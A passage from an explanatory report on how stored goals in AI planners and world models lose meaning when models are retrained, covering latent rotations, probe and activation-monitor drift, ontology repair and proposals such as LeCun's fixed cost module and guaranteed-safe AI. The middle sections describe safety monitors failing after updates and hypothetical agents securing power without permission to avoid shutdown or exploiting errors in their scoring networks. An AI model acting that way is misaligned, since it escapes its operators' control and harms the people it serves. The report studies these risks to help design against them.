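The subtraction matters because a robot can succeed without using its goal slot. Suppose 90% of crates reach the shelf when the shelf is the goal. If 85% also reach the shelf when the goal is the dock, the slot accounts for only five percentage points. Runs with a meaningless goal show what the robot does by default, as the "do something" test did for π0.

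With a planner, the inspector can also compare the outcome the model predicted with the real one:

| Result after changing the dock to the shelf | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A policy still delivers to the dock | It ignores the instruction | Try a meaningless instruction |
| A planner predicts the shelf, but the crate ends up elsewhere | The plan exploits a model error | Score the actual outcomes of the candidate plans |
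| A planner predicts the dock and delivers there | The proposals, value estimate or distance measure favours the dock | Replace one of these parts at a time |

*LIBERO-Plus* ran this kind of test on policies, but the usual tests of planners are less demanding. Andreoni and colleagues never replaced the goal. LeWorldModel's goals came from the same recordings as its starting scenes, so a system that just continued the recorded behaviour could appear to pursue the goal. Taking the goal from a different recording would help distinguish the two behaviours, provided the robot could reach that goal.

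The inspector can't try every goal, so the test should include some that are rare in the training data, where a preference outside the slot is most likely to affect behaviour. The result applies only to the version tested, so engineers need to repeat the test if they retrain any part of the system. Retraining the encoder can also change what the goal in the slot means.

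## Does a stored goal keep its meaning when the world model changes?

A change in the world model can change what a stored goal means, even if an engineer locks the goal slot and checks that its content stays the same. When the warehouse robot's position sensor slipped by three metres, at(crate, dock) stayed in the slot, but a crate in the aisle began to satisfy it. This can happen in more ways with a learned world model, because engineers retrain such models and training can alter any part of them.

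### Three causes of meaning drift

Let M be one version of the world model, M′ a later version, and g the content of the goal slot. Then let

S_M(g) = the set of states of the world that satisfy g under M

Meaning drift has occurred if g is unchanged but S_M(g) and S_M′(g) differ. To check this, someone has to describe the states without relying on either model, for instance by measuring the crate's position. Planners that pursue a vector often use only the distance to the goal, with no sharp line between success and failure. For them, drift means that the two versions of the model rank two states differently by their distance to the goal.

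| What changes | In the warehouse | What it takes to restore the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | The encoder still tells the dock, the shelf and the charging bay apart, but gives them new vectors | A map from old vectors to new ones |
| Grounding | A classifier called at_dock begins to accept crates on the ramp | A decision about which version was right |
| Vocabulary | The new model tracks pallet loads and has no variable for a single crate | A new statement of the goal in the new terms |

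Retraining can cause all three at once, but they are easier to understand separately.

### A goal vector after a quarter turn

The example and proof below come from no published paper. They follow from the form of a common training objective.

Suppose an encoder describes the robot's surroundings with two numbers, and the goal slot holds (1, 0), the vector for the dock. Engineers then retrain the model, which rotates the latent space by 90 degrees, so every vector (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

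| Place | Old vector | New vector | Squared distance from (1, 0) before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Shelf | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| Aisle | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| Charging bay | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The planner now heads for the charging bay, and by its own measure it succeeds perfectly.

Training does nothing to prevent this. Let f be the old encoder, p the old predictor and R the rotation. The new encoder is f′(o) = R f(o). The new predictor turns a vector back, predicts as before and turns the result again, so p′(z, a) = R p(R⁻¹z, a). For an observation o, an action a and the next observation o⁺, the squared prediction error is

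‖p′(f′(o), a) − f′(o⁺)‖² = ‖R p(f(o), a) − R f(o⁺)‖² = ‖p(f(o), a) − f(o⁺)‖²

The last step holds because a rotation preserves lengths.

LeWorldModel's objective also has a term that spreads the vectors out into a bell curve. If the curve has the same width in every direction (an isotropic Gaussian), its density at z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the length of z. A rotated cloud of vectors therefore fits the curve as well as the original. Since both terms are unchanged, the objective has the same value for both models. The same proof works for any rotation or reflection in any number of dimensions, as long as the predictor network is flexible enough to make the same predictions in the new coordinates.

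Two training runs that start from different random weights could therefore leave the space in very different orientations. Continued training from existing weights starts in the old orientation and will probably rotate the space less, but nothing in the objective returns it to that orientation.

Standard tests would not detect the problem either, because they encode each goal image with the current encoder. The goal and the predicted outcomes then rotate together, so every distance between them stays the same. The problem affects only goal vectors that were stored before retraining, which lose their meaning.

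A smaller turn may leave the stored goal matched to the same place. With four places spaced 90 degrees apart, the dock remains the closest match until the space has turned by 45 degrees. But if a hundred places are evenly spaced around the same circle, a turn of two degrees makes a neighbouring place the closest match.

### How far stored directions move

The nearest available measurements come from language models. Researchers often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept, and keep using it after the model has changed. They can use it as a linear probe, a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights. Applying an old probe to an updated model is much like giving an old goal vector to a planner with a retrained encoder.

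In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model: a chat model, and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of a stronger system. The direction separating unsafe prompts from safe ones had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

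Under simple assumptions, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between the two classes. That would be 82% to 86% for the reasoning models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. A likely reason is that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, so it couldn't affect the score.

AUC measures only the order of the scores, but a goal that is either met or not met also needs a cutoff. At the default cutoff, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. After a similar shift in the warehouse, the dock could still rank first while more places around it began to count as the dock.

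Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, got less reassuring results from 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which only stores the weights less precisely, did so in 1% to 3% of cases.

The two studies are compatible where they overlap. Duan's most stable probes used XSTest, the same prompt set Tsatsos used for training. Only 8% of the results for those probes showed a large drop, compared with 57% for probes that detect personal information. Whether a stored direction survives therefore depends heavily on the concept it represents.

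When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost accuracy. The models still represented the distinction, but its direction had moved, so the loss came mostly from a change of coordinates. Such changes aren't always pure rotations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a rotation corrected only about half of the drift. Correcting the rest required a map that also changed lengths and angles.

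Some directions turn much further than those Tsatsos measured. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a direction related to reasoning and memorisation before and after reinforcement learning. The cosine between the two versions averaged 0.45 (63 degrees) across the model's layers, with a minimum of 0.17 (80 degrees). In the four-place warehouse, a turn of either size would send the robot to the wrong place.

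An engineer who monitors only overall similarity can miss changes like these. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96. The similarity was as low as 0.56 when the same activations were broken down into sparse features, which are patterns from a large dictionary with only a few active at once.

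*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses two measures that help distinguish changed coordinates from changed grounding. One is how far a model's representations of various entities move, which was about 11% under ordinary fine-tuning and 5% under a gentler method. The other is how much those representations rearrange relative to each other. If they all move together, a single map can restore an old goal vector, but if they rearrange, the model may also have changed which things it treats as alike.

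### A change of meaning during one conversation

Grounding can shift even without retraining. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents factuality in the activations of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. They paired yes-or-no questions with both answers and trained a classifier to tell from the activations which answer was true.

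When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones on their first direction. That direction might have been tracking which answer suited the situation, so they fitted a new one that also had to score true answers higher on opposite day.

They then inserted ready-made conversations into the model's context as though it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each turn, they measured

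margin = the sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. It became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, so the direction now marked false answers as factual. The model's own accuracy changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, it fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

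Different statements came to fall on the "factual" side, which is a change of grounding. A rotation of the whole space would have disrupted the general questions as well. If an agent's goal slot held this direction and its task was to write the most factual report it could, it might favour different claims at the end of the conversation than at the beginning, even though its weights and the vector in the slot were the same.

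Lampinen and colleagues interpret the shift as role-playing rather than a change of belief. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories presented as fiction had much less effect.

The evidence covers only a few conversations and doesn't establish that this direction causes the model's answers. But in separate experiments, Lampinen and colleagues added a direction to the activations to influence the next answer, and in some cases the effect reversed later in the conversation. Those results are a more direct reason for caution about using such a direction as a goal.

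### Translating a goal into a new model

A new model can also divide the world into different states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent with a utility function U that assigns a number to every state of its old model, O₀. The agent then adopts a better model, O₁, whose states have no utilities. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is its account of what exists.

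His solution is a map φ from new states to old ones, which lets the agent give a new state s the utility U(φ(s)). A new state may not match any single old one, so φ assigns it a probability for each old state, and the agent averages the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map ψ in the other direction. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) He wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. It should be possible to predict what an action does in O₁ by translating the state into O₀, predicting there and translating the result back. Let Tᵢˣ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action x in model Oᵢ, and let Aᵢ give the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The best maps minimise

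Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of each matrix. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The two sensor terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words rather than his printed formula, which has an extra factor in those terms that makes the matrices impossible to multiply.

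He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for the maps with a simple hill-climbing program, which got stuck in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

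```
          new 1   new 2   new 3   new 4   new 5
old 1       1       0       0       0       0
old 2       0       1     0.503     0       0
old 3       0       0     0.496     1       0
old 4       0       0       0       0       1
```

Each column shows which old cells a new cell corresponds to. The new middle cell is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying them by the matrix gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

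This goal was easy to translate because the agent's sensors identify the right end in both models. If the goal had been old cell 2, the same matrix would have given new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of 0.503. The 0.503 would come from fitting the two models together, not from anyone deciding that standing in the middle is worth about half as much as reaching the goal.

The criterion also ignores the names of states, as de Blanc intended. Like an encoder trained on too few rules, it could therefore swap the dock and the shelf if they played identical roles in the old model. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally impractical for large models.

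### Diamonds and specifications

A well-known thought experiment shows why even a precise goal can be hard to translate. An agent has to make as much diamond as possible, and its designers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Their model of physics treats atoms as basic objects and labels carbon as type 6, so the agent can count type 6 objects that have four type 6 neighbours. The agent then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its new model has no type 6 objects.

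A person would now define carbon as any nucleus with six protons. But that is a new definition, and no known general formula would produce it. It also raises the question of whether the heavier isotope carbon-14 counts, which the old model could not express, and any answer partly decides what the goal is.

Forbidding the agent to change its vocabulary doesn't help. If it can consider only universes made of basic atoms, its best explanation of the evidence might be that a giant computer, built of such atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's sensors. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer.

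This kind of problem can arise without new physics. A warehouse model could stop representing individual crates because it can predict the camera images more efficiently by representing pallet loads.

Agents that learn their model from scratch face the problem from the start, because the designer has to write the goal before the model exists. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed writing the goal as a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures. The agent first learns a model, then matches the specification to structures in it. Hibbard wanted utility to depend on the modelled world and not directly on sensor readings, so that an agent would gain nothing by tampering with its sensors.

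In one of Hibbard's examples, the world has three hidden yes-or-no variables, and the agent observes two of them. Its goal concerns "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent learns a model with exactly one such variable, so the specification matches it. Hibbard warns that a learned model could instead contain no match, or several. With no match, the agent either fails or keeps exploring to find one. The match may also change as the agent keeps learning, in which case the goal's meaning would drift even though its specification stayed the same.

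Hibbard expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that match the learned model. But he assumed a matching procedure and did not build one for realistic models, so his examples don't test matching, which is the hardest step.

### A planner that repaired its own predicates

Some symbolic planners could change part of their vocabulary automatically. *Dynamic, automatic, first-order ontology repair by diagnosis of failed plan execution* (McNeill and Bundy) describes an agent that carries out plans by asking other agents for services. When a step fails, the agent looks for a mismatch between its own predicates and the questions the other agents asked just before the failure.

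In the paper's main example, the planning agent (PA) tries to register a researcher for a conference. It expects the registration agent to ask whether it has enough money, which it represents as (Money PA 100). The registration agent instead asks about (Money PA Credit-Card ?Amount) and then refuses the request. The planning agent infers that its predicate lacks an argument for the method of payment. It adds the argument everywhere the predicate occurs, makes a new plan and completes the registration.

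The conversation had revealed that the missing value was "credit card", but in other facts that use the predicate, the agent can insert only a placeholder. It can't use those facts for planning until someone replaces the placeholders with actual values. McNeill, Bundy and Walton (2004), in *Facilitating Agent Communication through Detecting, Diagnosing and Refining Ontological Mismatch*, give the example of an agent that has recorded (Money 10) and then learns that amounts need a currency. The old record doesn't show whether it meant dollars, pounds or euros.

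The same gap would appear in a goal. If an operator had told the agent to end the day with (Money 10), the repaired goal would be missing a currency, and only the operator could say which one they meant. This is better than a rotated vector in one respect, because the planner can detect that the currency is missing.

McNeill and Bundy also compared different versions of existing ontologies. Their system could repair 38.8% of the mismatches, or 70.8% after they excluded those they considered irrelevant to it, such as changes that no failed plan could reveal. The system assumes that other agents are honest and correct, and that their vocabularies were originally similar to its own. It also begins a repair only when a plan fails, so a robot that delivers crates to the charging bay without difficulty would never trigger one.

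### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described the general difficulty in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*. People usually care about things they infer rather than observe directly. A warehouse manager wants a crate to be intact, but no pixel in a camera image means "intact". Whether the crate is intact is a latent variable, which the manager infers from images, sounds and customers' complaints. To give a robot this goal, someone has to identify the corresponding variable in the robot's model.

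Wentworth argues that a learned model may have no variable matching the one a goal refers to. Two models can predict the same observations equally well and still use different latent variables. Suppose damaged crates sometimes rattle and sometimes leak. The manager's model might explain both with a single variable for damage, while the robot's model uses one variable for loose contents and another for cracked walls. Even if the robot predicts rattles and leaks perfectly, someone still has to decide whether a crate with loose contents and uncracked walls counts as intact.

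More accurate prediction therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. The argument also applies to an agent whose model never changes, because the goal must first be translated from a person's model into the agent's. Meaning drift is the same translation problem recurring whenever the agent's model changes.

### Do capable models share concepts?

The pointers problem shows that a matching variable is not guaranteed, which leaves open how often one exists. Wentworth and David Lorell later studied conditions under which it must exist, using what they call natural latents. In a simple case, a variable is a natural latent for two observations if it meets two conditions:

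- The observations are independent of each other once the variable is known.
- Each observation is enough to determine the variable.

Suppose two cameras each show where a crate is, and their images have nothing else in common. The crate's location is then a natural latent. Take any other model that makes the same predictions and has a variable Z that accounts for everything the images share, so that the images are independent once Z is known. Each image determines the crate's location, and the locations they give always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Z must determine the location. The other model therefore contains the crate's location, though it may represent it differently.

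This is a strong result for concepts that leave evidence in many places. It is less reassuring for damage that only one sensor can detect, because the second condition fails. The result also assumes that the two models make at least approximately the same predictions, but a value-equivalent model like MuZero's can leave out whatever its training rewards didn't depend on.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that as neural networks become larger and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They tested whether different networks treat the same items as similar, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models. However, the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether this is strong or weak.

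*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports that a simple linear map, fitted on neutral text, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment from one language model to another. The transferred probes achieved 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. This suggests that the models represent these concepts similarly, but in different coordinates.

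Transfer worked less well for steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour). In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the transferred direction kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its accuracy. Even within a single model, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering. A goal has to guide behaviour, so accuracy at detecting the concept may overstate how well a translated goal would work.

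World models trained on the same task can also differ in which states they represent as similar. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's latent distances followed the true differences between states much less closely than DINO-WM's did. These are small systems, and larger ones may differ less. But in tests by Lampinen and colleagues, meanings shifted most during a conversation in the largest Gemma model and changed little in the smallest.

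High agreement on ordinary examples wouldn't be enough either, because a planner can exploit a rare error in a translated goal just as it can exploit one in its predictions. For example, it might choose an unusual position on the ramp that the translated goal misclassifies as the dock.

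## Which proposals try to keep a goal's meaning fixed, and how far do they succeed?

Yann LeCun proposes to keep an agent's goals from drifting by putting its basic motives in a module that training cannot alter. He set out this design, which he calls objective-driven AI, in the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of the agents that his company, AMI Labs, is working on.

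### LeCun's fixed cost module

An agent of this kind plans in much the same way as LeWorldModel. The main addition is in how the planner scores a sequence of actions. In its simplest form:

total cost = T(ẑ_H) + G(ẑ_1) + G(ẑ_2) + … + G(ẑ_H)

T is the task cost, which depends on the last predicted state and changes from job to job. G stands for the guardrail costs, which apply to every predicted state. For the warehouse robot, T could be the crate's distance from the dock, and G could be very large whenever the crate blocks the fire exit.

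The 2022 paper also describes an intrinsic cost, a module that gives each present or predicted state a single number for the agent's "discomfort". LeCun suggested, for example, that extreme heat or low energy reserves might raise the cost and that joy in nearby people might lower it. He wrote that this module "must be immutable and not subject to learning", because behaviour could otherwise drift. A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost.

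Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on agents with this kind of architecture, collected these passages and replied to them in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable agents, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost, which LeCun covers in a few sentence fragments.

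### What should the fixed module contain?

Some of LeCun's suggestions could make an agent harder to control. For example, if a robot has a cost for low battery charge and predicts that staff might not recharge it, plans that secure power without permission get a lower cost. Byrnes argues that removing the battery cost wouldn't be enough, because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reason to acquire resources and stay switched on.

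The terms for kindness are difficult for another reason, since nobody knows how to write "joy in nearby people" as a formula. Byrnes had to guess at the method LeCun had in mind:

1. Record what the robot sees and hears as it moves around.
2. Have people rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby people are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain.
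3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the rest.
4. Train a network to predict this score from any frame, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip so that they thank it constantly. The frozen network might give this scene an excellent score, because the raters never saw anything like it and so never labeled it as bad.

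In this design, the learned scoring network has to evaluate unfamiliar scenes, and the learned critic has to evaluate unfamiliar plans. The planner searches for low costs, so it tends to find these networks' errors, just as it finds plans that work only in the world model. Freezing the scoring network also preserves its errors. In the warehouse, a frozen network that detects people in danger might indicate that no one is in danger when a crate covers the camera.

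Byrnes argues that although LeCun's paper sets out a vision and every module in it needs more work, researchers should settle the contents of this module first, because it determines whether a highly capable agent would be safe to build at all. He also considers penalising plans unlike those the agent has met before, but expects the simplest versions to severely limit its ability to learn and do research. He relies on thought experiments rather than measurements, and his worst cases involve agents far more capable than LeWorldModel. However, tests on much simpler planners provide good evidence for the underlying mechanism, in which a search finds errors in whatever scores its plans.

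### A fixed module with changing inputs

A commenter on the post pointed out that LeCun's cost module reads latent vectors rather than camera images. Byrnes replied that this could make the labelling much harder, because people would have to rate vectors they can't interpret. He then asked how an immutable module is supposed to work if its inputs keep changing as the other networks learn.

In the example of a latent space that makes a quarter turn, suppose a guardrail keeps the robot out of the charging bay by adding a cost near the bay's vector, (0, −1). After the turn, (0, −1) is the vector for the aisle. The guardrail's weights haven't changed, but it now keeps the robot out of the aisle and lets it into the charging bay. LeCun recommends adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, so his agents would keep learning. Engineers could, however,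 confine the changes to the dynamics.

Roman Leventov, another participant in the discussion, gave two answers. One was to train separate networks that turn the world model's states into readable text. A cost could then refer to the text, whose words stay the same when the vectors change. But these networks also read the changing vectors, so engineers would have to keep retraining them. Leventov did not know how to start training them alongside the critic but thought engineers could probably solve this.

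His other answer was that "immutable" can be understood as learning very slowly. If the world model also learns slowly enough, the critic, the interpreting networks and people's understanding of the system can keep up with it. He suggested that the model's most abstract levels might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time.

Slow learning only postpones drift unless something corrects it along the way. Forty-five updates that each rotate the representation space by two degrees add up to a quarter turn. Slow learning does give engineers time to check the cost function after each update, while the change is still small. But a model that hardly changes can't learn much, and LeCun's lecture treats fast adaptation as the essence of intelligence.

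### Remedies for stored vectors

More specific remedies come from robotics and image search. In image search, a company may store millions of vectors that become useless when it trains a better encoder. The table shows how five of these remedies deal with the three causes of meaning drift.

| Remedy | New coordinates | Changed grounding | Changed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder | Prevents it | Prevents it while the camera and surroundings stay the same | Prevents it, but also rules out new concepts |
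| Encode stored examples again | Corrects it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Train the new encoder to suit an old classifier | Prevents it in the directions the classifier uses | Limits it on labelled images | Keeps the labelled distinctions |
| Tie vectors to physical measurements | No effect by itself | Limits it for measured quantities | Keeps the measured quantities |
| Translate old vectors into new ones | Corrects it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

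**Freezing the encoder** is the simplest remedy. DINO-WM's encoder never changes, so the vector for a stored photograph stays the same however often engineers retrain the dynamics. This needn't make planning worse. In one set of tests, DINO-WM beat LeWorldModel, which trains its own encoder, on two of four standard tasks and lost on the other two. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* that DINO-WM relies on large-scale pretraining and needs a lot of computation to predict a vector for every patch of the image.

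A frozen encoder also can't learn a distinction it lacks. If its vectors don't register hairline cracks, recordings from the warehouse won't change that. Freezing doesn't protect the goal from changes in the warehouse either. If someone moves the camera or repaints the floor, the same crate on the dock produces a different image and so a different vector. In LeWorldModel's Reacher tests, a slightly shifted floor pattern was enough to mislead the planner.

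**Encoding the goal again.** If the encoder has to change, an operator can store the goal photograph instead of its vector and encode it again with the new encoder after every update. After the quarter turn, the photograph of the dock gets the vector (0, 1), and the planner heads for the dock again. Image-search engineers call re-encoding stored images backfilling. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) explains that backfilling can take too much computation to be practical for collections of millions or billions of images. A goal needs far fewer images, so encoding them again would take very little computation.

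One photograph restores the coordinates, but it can't show whether the new encoder still captures the details that matter. A larger set can help. Suppose the operator keeps 50 photographs of crates that count as being at the dock and 50 of crates that don't, including some halfway up the ramp. After each update, an engineer fits a classifier to the vectors for half the photographs and tests it on the rest. If accuracy falls from 98% to 70%, the encoder has probably lost a distinction the goal depends on, and a person has to decide what to do.

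This approach keeps the labelled examples fixed and lets the cost module's weights change with the encoder, whereas LeCun wants to keep the module itself fixed. One advantage is that people can look at the examples and see what they mean. But this doesn't resolve Byrnes's objection, because 100 photographs don't determine how most situations should be judged, and each new encoder may generalise from them differently.

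### Training a new encoder to suit an old classifier

Shen and colleagues wanted companies to be able to update an encoder without backfilling. They first tried a penalty on the squared distance between an image's new vector and its old one, but the resulting encoder failed their test of compatibility. The method that worked has this training objective:

loss = L(new classifier, new encoder) + λ L(old classifier, new encoder)

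L measures errors in identifying the person in a photograph, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The old classifier stays fixed, so the second term is small only if that classifier can identify people from the new encoder's vectors.

Shen and colleagues count the new encoder as compatible if comparing its vectors with stored vectors from the old encoder gives better results than using the old encoder for both. They trained face-recognition models on 1.7 million images and report that the new models met this test with minimal loss of accuracy.

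LeCun's cost module similarly needs a fixed classifier that keeps working while the encoder learns. Suppose a fixed rule classifies a vector as "dock" when its first number is greater than 0.5. The rule would be wrong after the quarter turn, so the added term would discourage training from rotating the latent space that way. LeWorldModel's training objective lacks this constraint because rotating the latent space does not affect it.

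The protection is limited because an ordinary linear classifier may not use every direction in the vector space. It computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, with one list of weights per class. With 192 numbers per vector and four classes (dock, shelf, aisle and charging bay), it uses at most four directions, so training could rotate the other 188 dimensions without changing any score. A guardrail that relies on the classifier would still work, but the stored vector for a whole goal photograph might not. Shen and colleagues had less reason to worry about this, since their training images show 59,000 people and each vector has only 128 numbers.

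Their choice of labels also affects which of the old encoder's mistakes the new one repeats. The basic method uses correct labels, so the new encoder can correctly place scenes that the old one misplaced. One variant instead trains the new encoder so that the old classifier gives similar answers for the old and new vectors. If the old system classified crates on the ramp as being at the dock, this variant would train the new one to do the same.

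Later researchers were less optimistic about accuracy. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) reports that compatible training makes new vectors clearly worse at distinguishing items, because they must match imperfect old ones. It recommends re-encoding stored images gradually while the search system stays in use. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) leaves the new encoder unchanged and trains a small add-on to convert its vectors, with extra loss terms to preserve what the new encoder has learned.

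This conflict also applies to goals. Engineers retrain an encoder partly to change how it treats some scenes, but compatibility with the old encoder limits those changes. The limit is useful if the old encoder was right about the dock, but harmful if it was wrong.

### Tying the vectors to measurements

Liu and colleagues add two terms to the training of a model like LeWorldModel. One is inverse dynamics, as in PLDM. The other is state alignment, in which a network recovers measured physical quantities, such as positions and velocities, from two successive vectors. The model needs these measurements only during training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

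| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Inverse dynamics only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Reacher | 86 | 79 | 63 | 85 |
| Push-T | 96 | 74 | 83 | 98 |
| Cube | 74 | 86 | 85 | 87 |

The first two columns come from Maes and colleagues. Liu and colleagues averaged the other two over three training runs, with 50 problems each. State alignment outperformed inverse dynamics in every task, by the most in Reacher. The Cube results are weak evidence, because Bhosikar and colleagues found that the cube often started close enough to its goal to count as a success.

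These tests used freshly encoded goals. Liu and colleagues did not retrain a model and reuse an old goal vector, and their training objective does not guarantee that an old vector would still work. The network that recovers the physical state is trained together with the encoder. If the latent space rotates, the network's first layer can rotate the vectors back, so it recovers the same state with the same error. The inverse dynamics network can do the same, and a rotation doesn't change the prediction error either. The objective can therefore have the same value in every orientation of the latent space, even though the vectors now contain reliable physical information.

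The physical quantities themselves keep their meaning. An operator could store the goal as "crate at x = 12.0 m, y = 3.5 m", and the planner could compare these coordinates with the state recovered from each predicted vector. The goal would then not depend on any encoder's coordinates, and it would leave the robot's position unspecified. Liu and colleagues plan by latent distance, so their results don't show how well this would work. A planner could still exploit errors in the network that recovers the state. Getting the measurements is also a problem in practice, since a warehouse could track where its crates are but has no sensor for whether they are "intact".

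### Translating old vectors

Another option is to let the new encoder learn freely and then find a map from old vectors to new ones. *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (2021) proposes this for image search and notes that a perfect map would make the original images unnecessary.

In the quarter-turn example, two known places are enough to find the linear map from the old vectors to the new ones. The shelf's vector changed from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), and the aisle's changed from (−1, 0) to (0, −1). Only one linear map makes both changes, and it sends the old goal vector (1, 0) to (0, 1), the new vector for the dock. The engineer could therefore update the goal without a photograph of the dock.

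Maps between real encoders can also be accurate. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites Drift-Adapter, which maps search queries from the new encoder into the old encoder's space. It reportedly keeps 95% to 99% of the recall (the share of relevant items a search finds) that full re-encoding would give. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) mentions Embedding-Converter, which converts vectors from one model to another. But according to *When the Bill Falls*, a company that wants to move completely to the new model only postpones re-encoding by reusing its old vectors.

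High recall is less reassuring for a goal than for a search, because a planner can exploit a single rare error, while a search engine that misses one item in 50 is still useful. And if the new encoder groups scenes differently, the map will produce a compromise that nobody chose, as de Blanc's map did for the corridor.

### Specifications and proofs

Engineers can avoid stored vectors by writing the goal in a formal language, but then the world model has to contain the terms that the language uses. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make this requirement part of a general approach to AI safety. They propose systems with three components:

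- a world model that describes how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. It might prove that the robot brakes whenever it receives a stop signal, but to prove that no crate will ever block the fire exit, the verifier needs a model that distinguishes a blocked exit from a clear one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification.

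One proposal ranks specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want. At level 3, people write limited safety properties by hand. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks determine which physical states match human concepts such as "blocked". The proposal also ranks world models, from black-box simulators to models that human experts have fully audited.

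They also want every specification to be one that a system can satisfy completely, so that a planner has nothing more to gain once its plan meets the specification. If a score has no upper limit, a planner can always gain by searching for more extreme outcomes.

A vocabulary that people wrote and audited doesn't change when engineers retrain a network, so using one can prevent drift caused by new coordinates or a new vocabulary. Grounding remains a problem at level 4, because if engineers retrain the network that recognises a blocked exit, the formula stays the same but may apply to different scenes. The old proof then no longer covers the system.

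### Is the world too complex to specify?

One objection is that nobody could build a world model accurate enough for such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the verifier can allow for the model's errors. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this minimum probability is about 98% for 25 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

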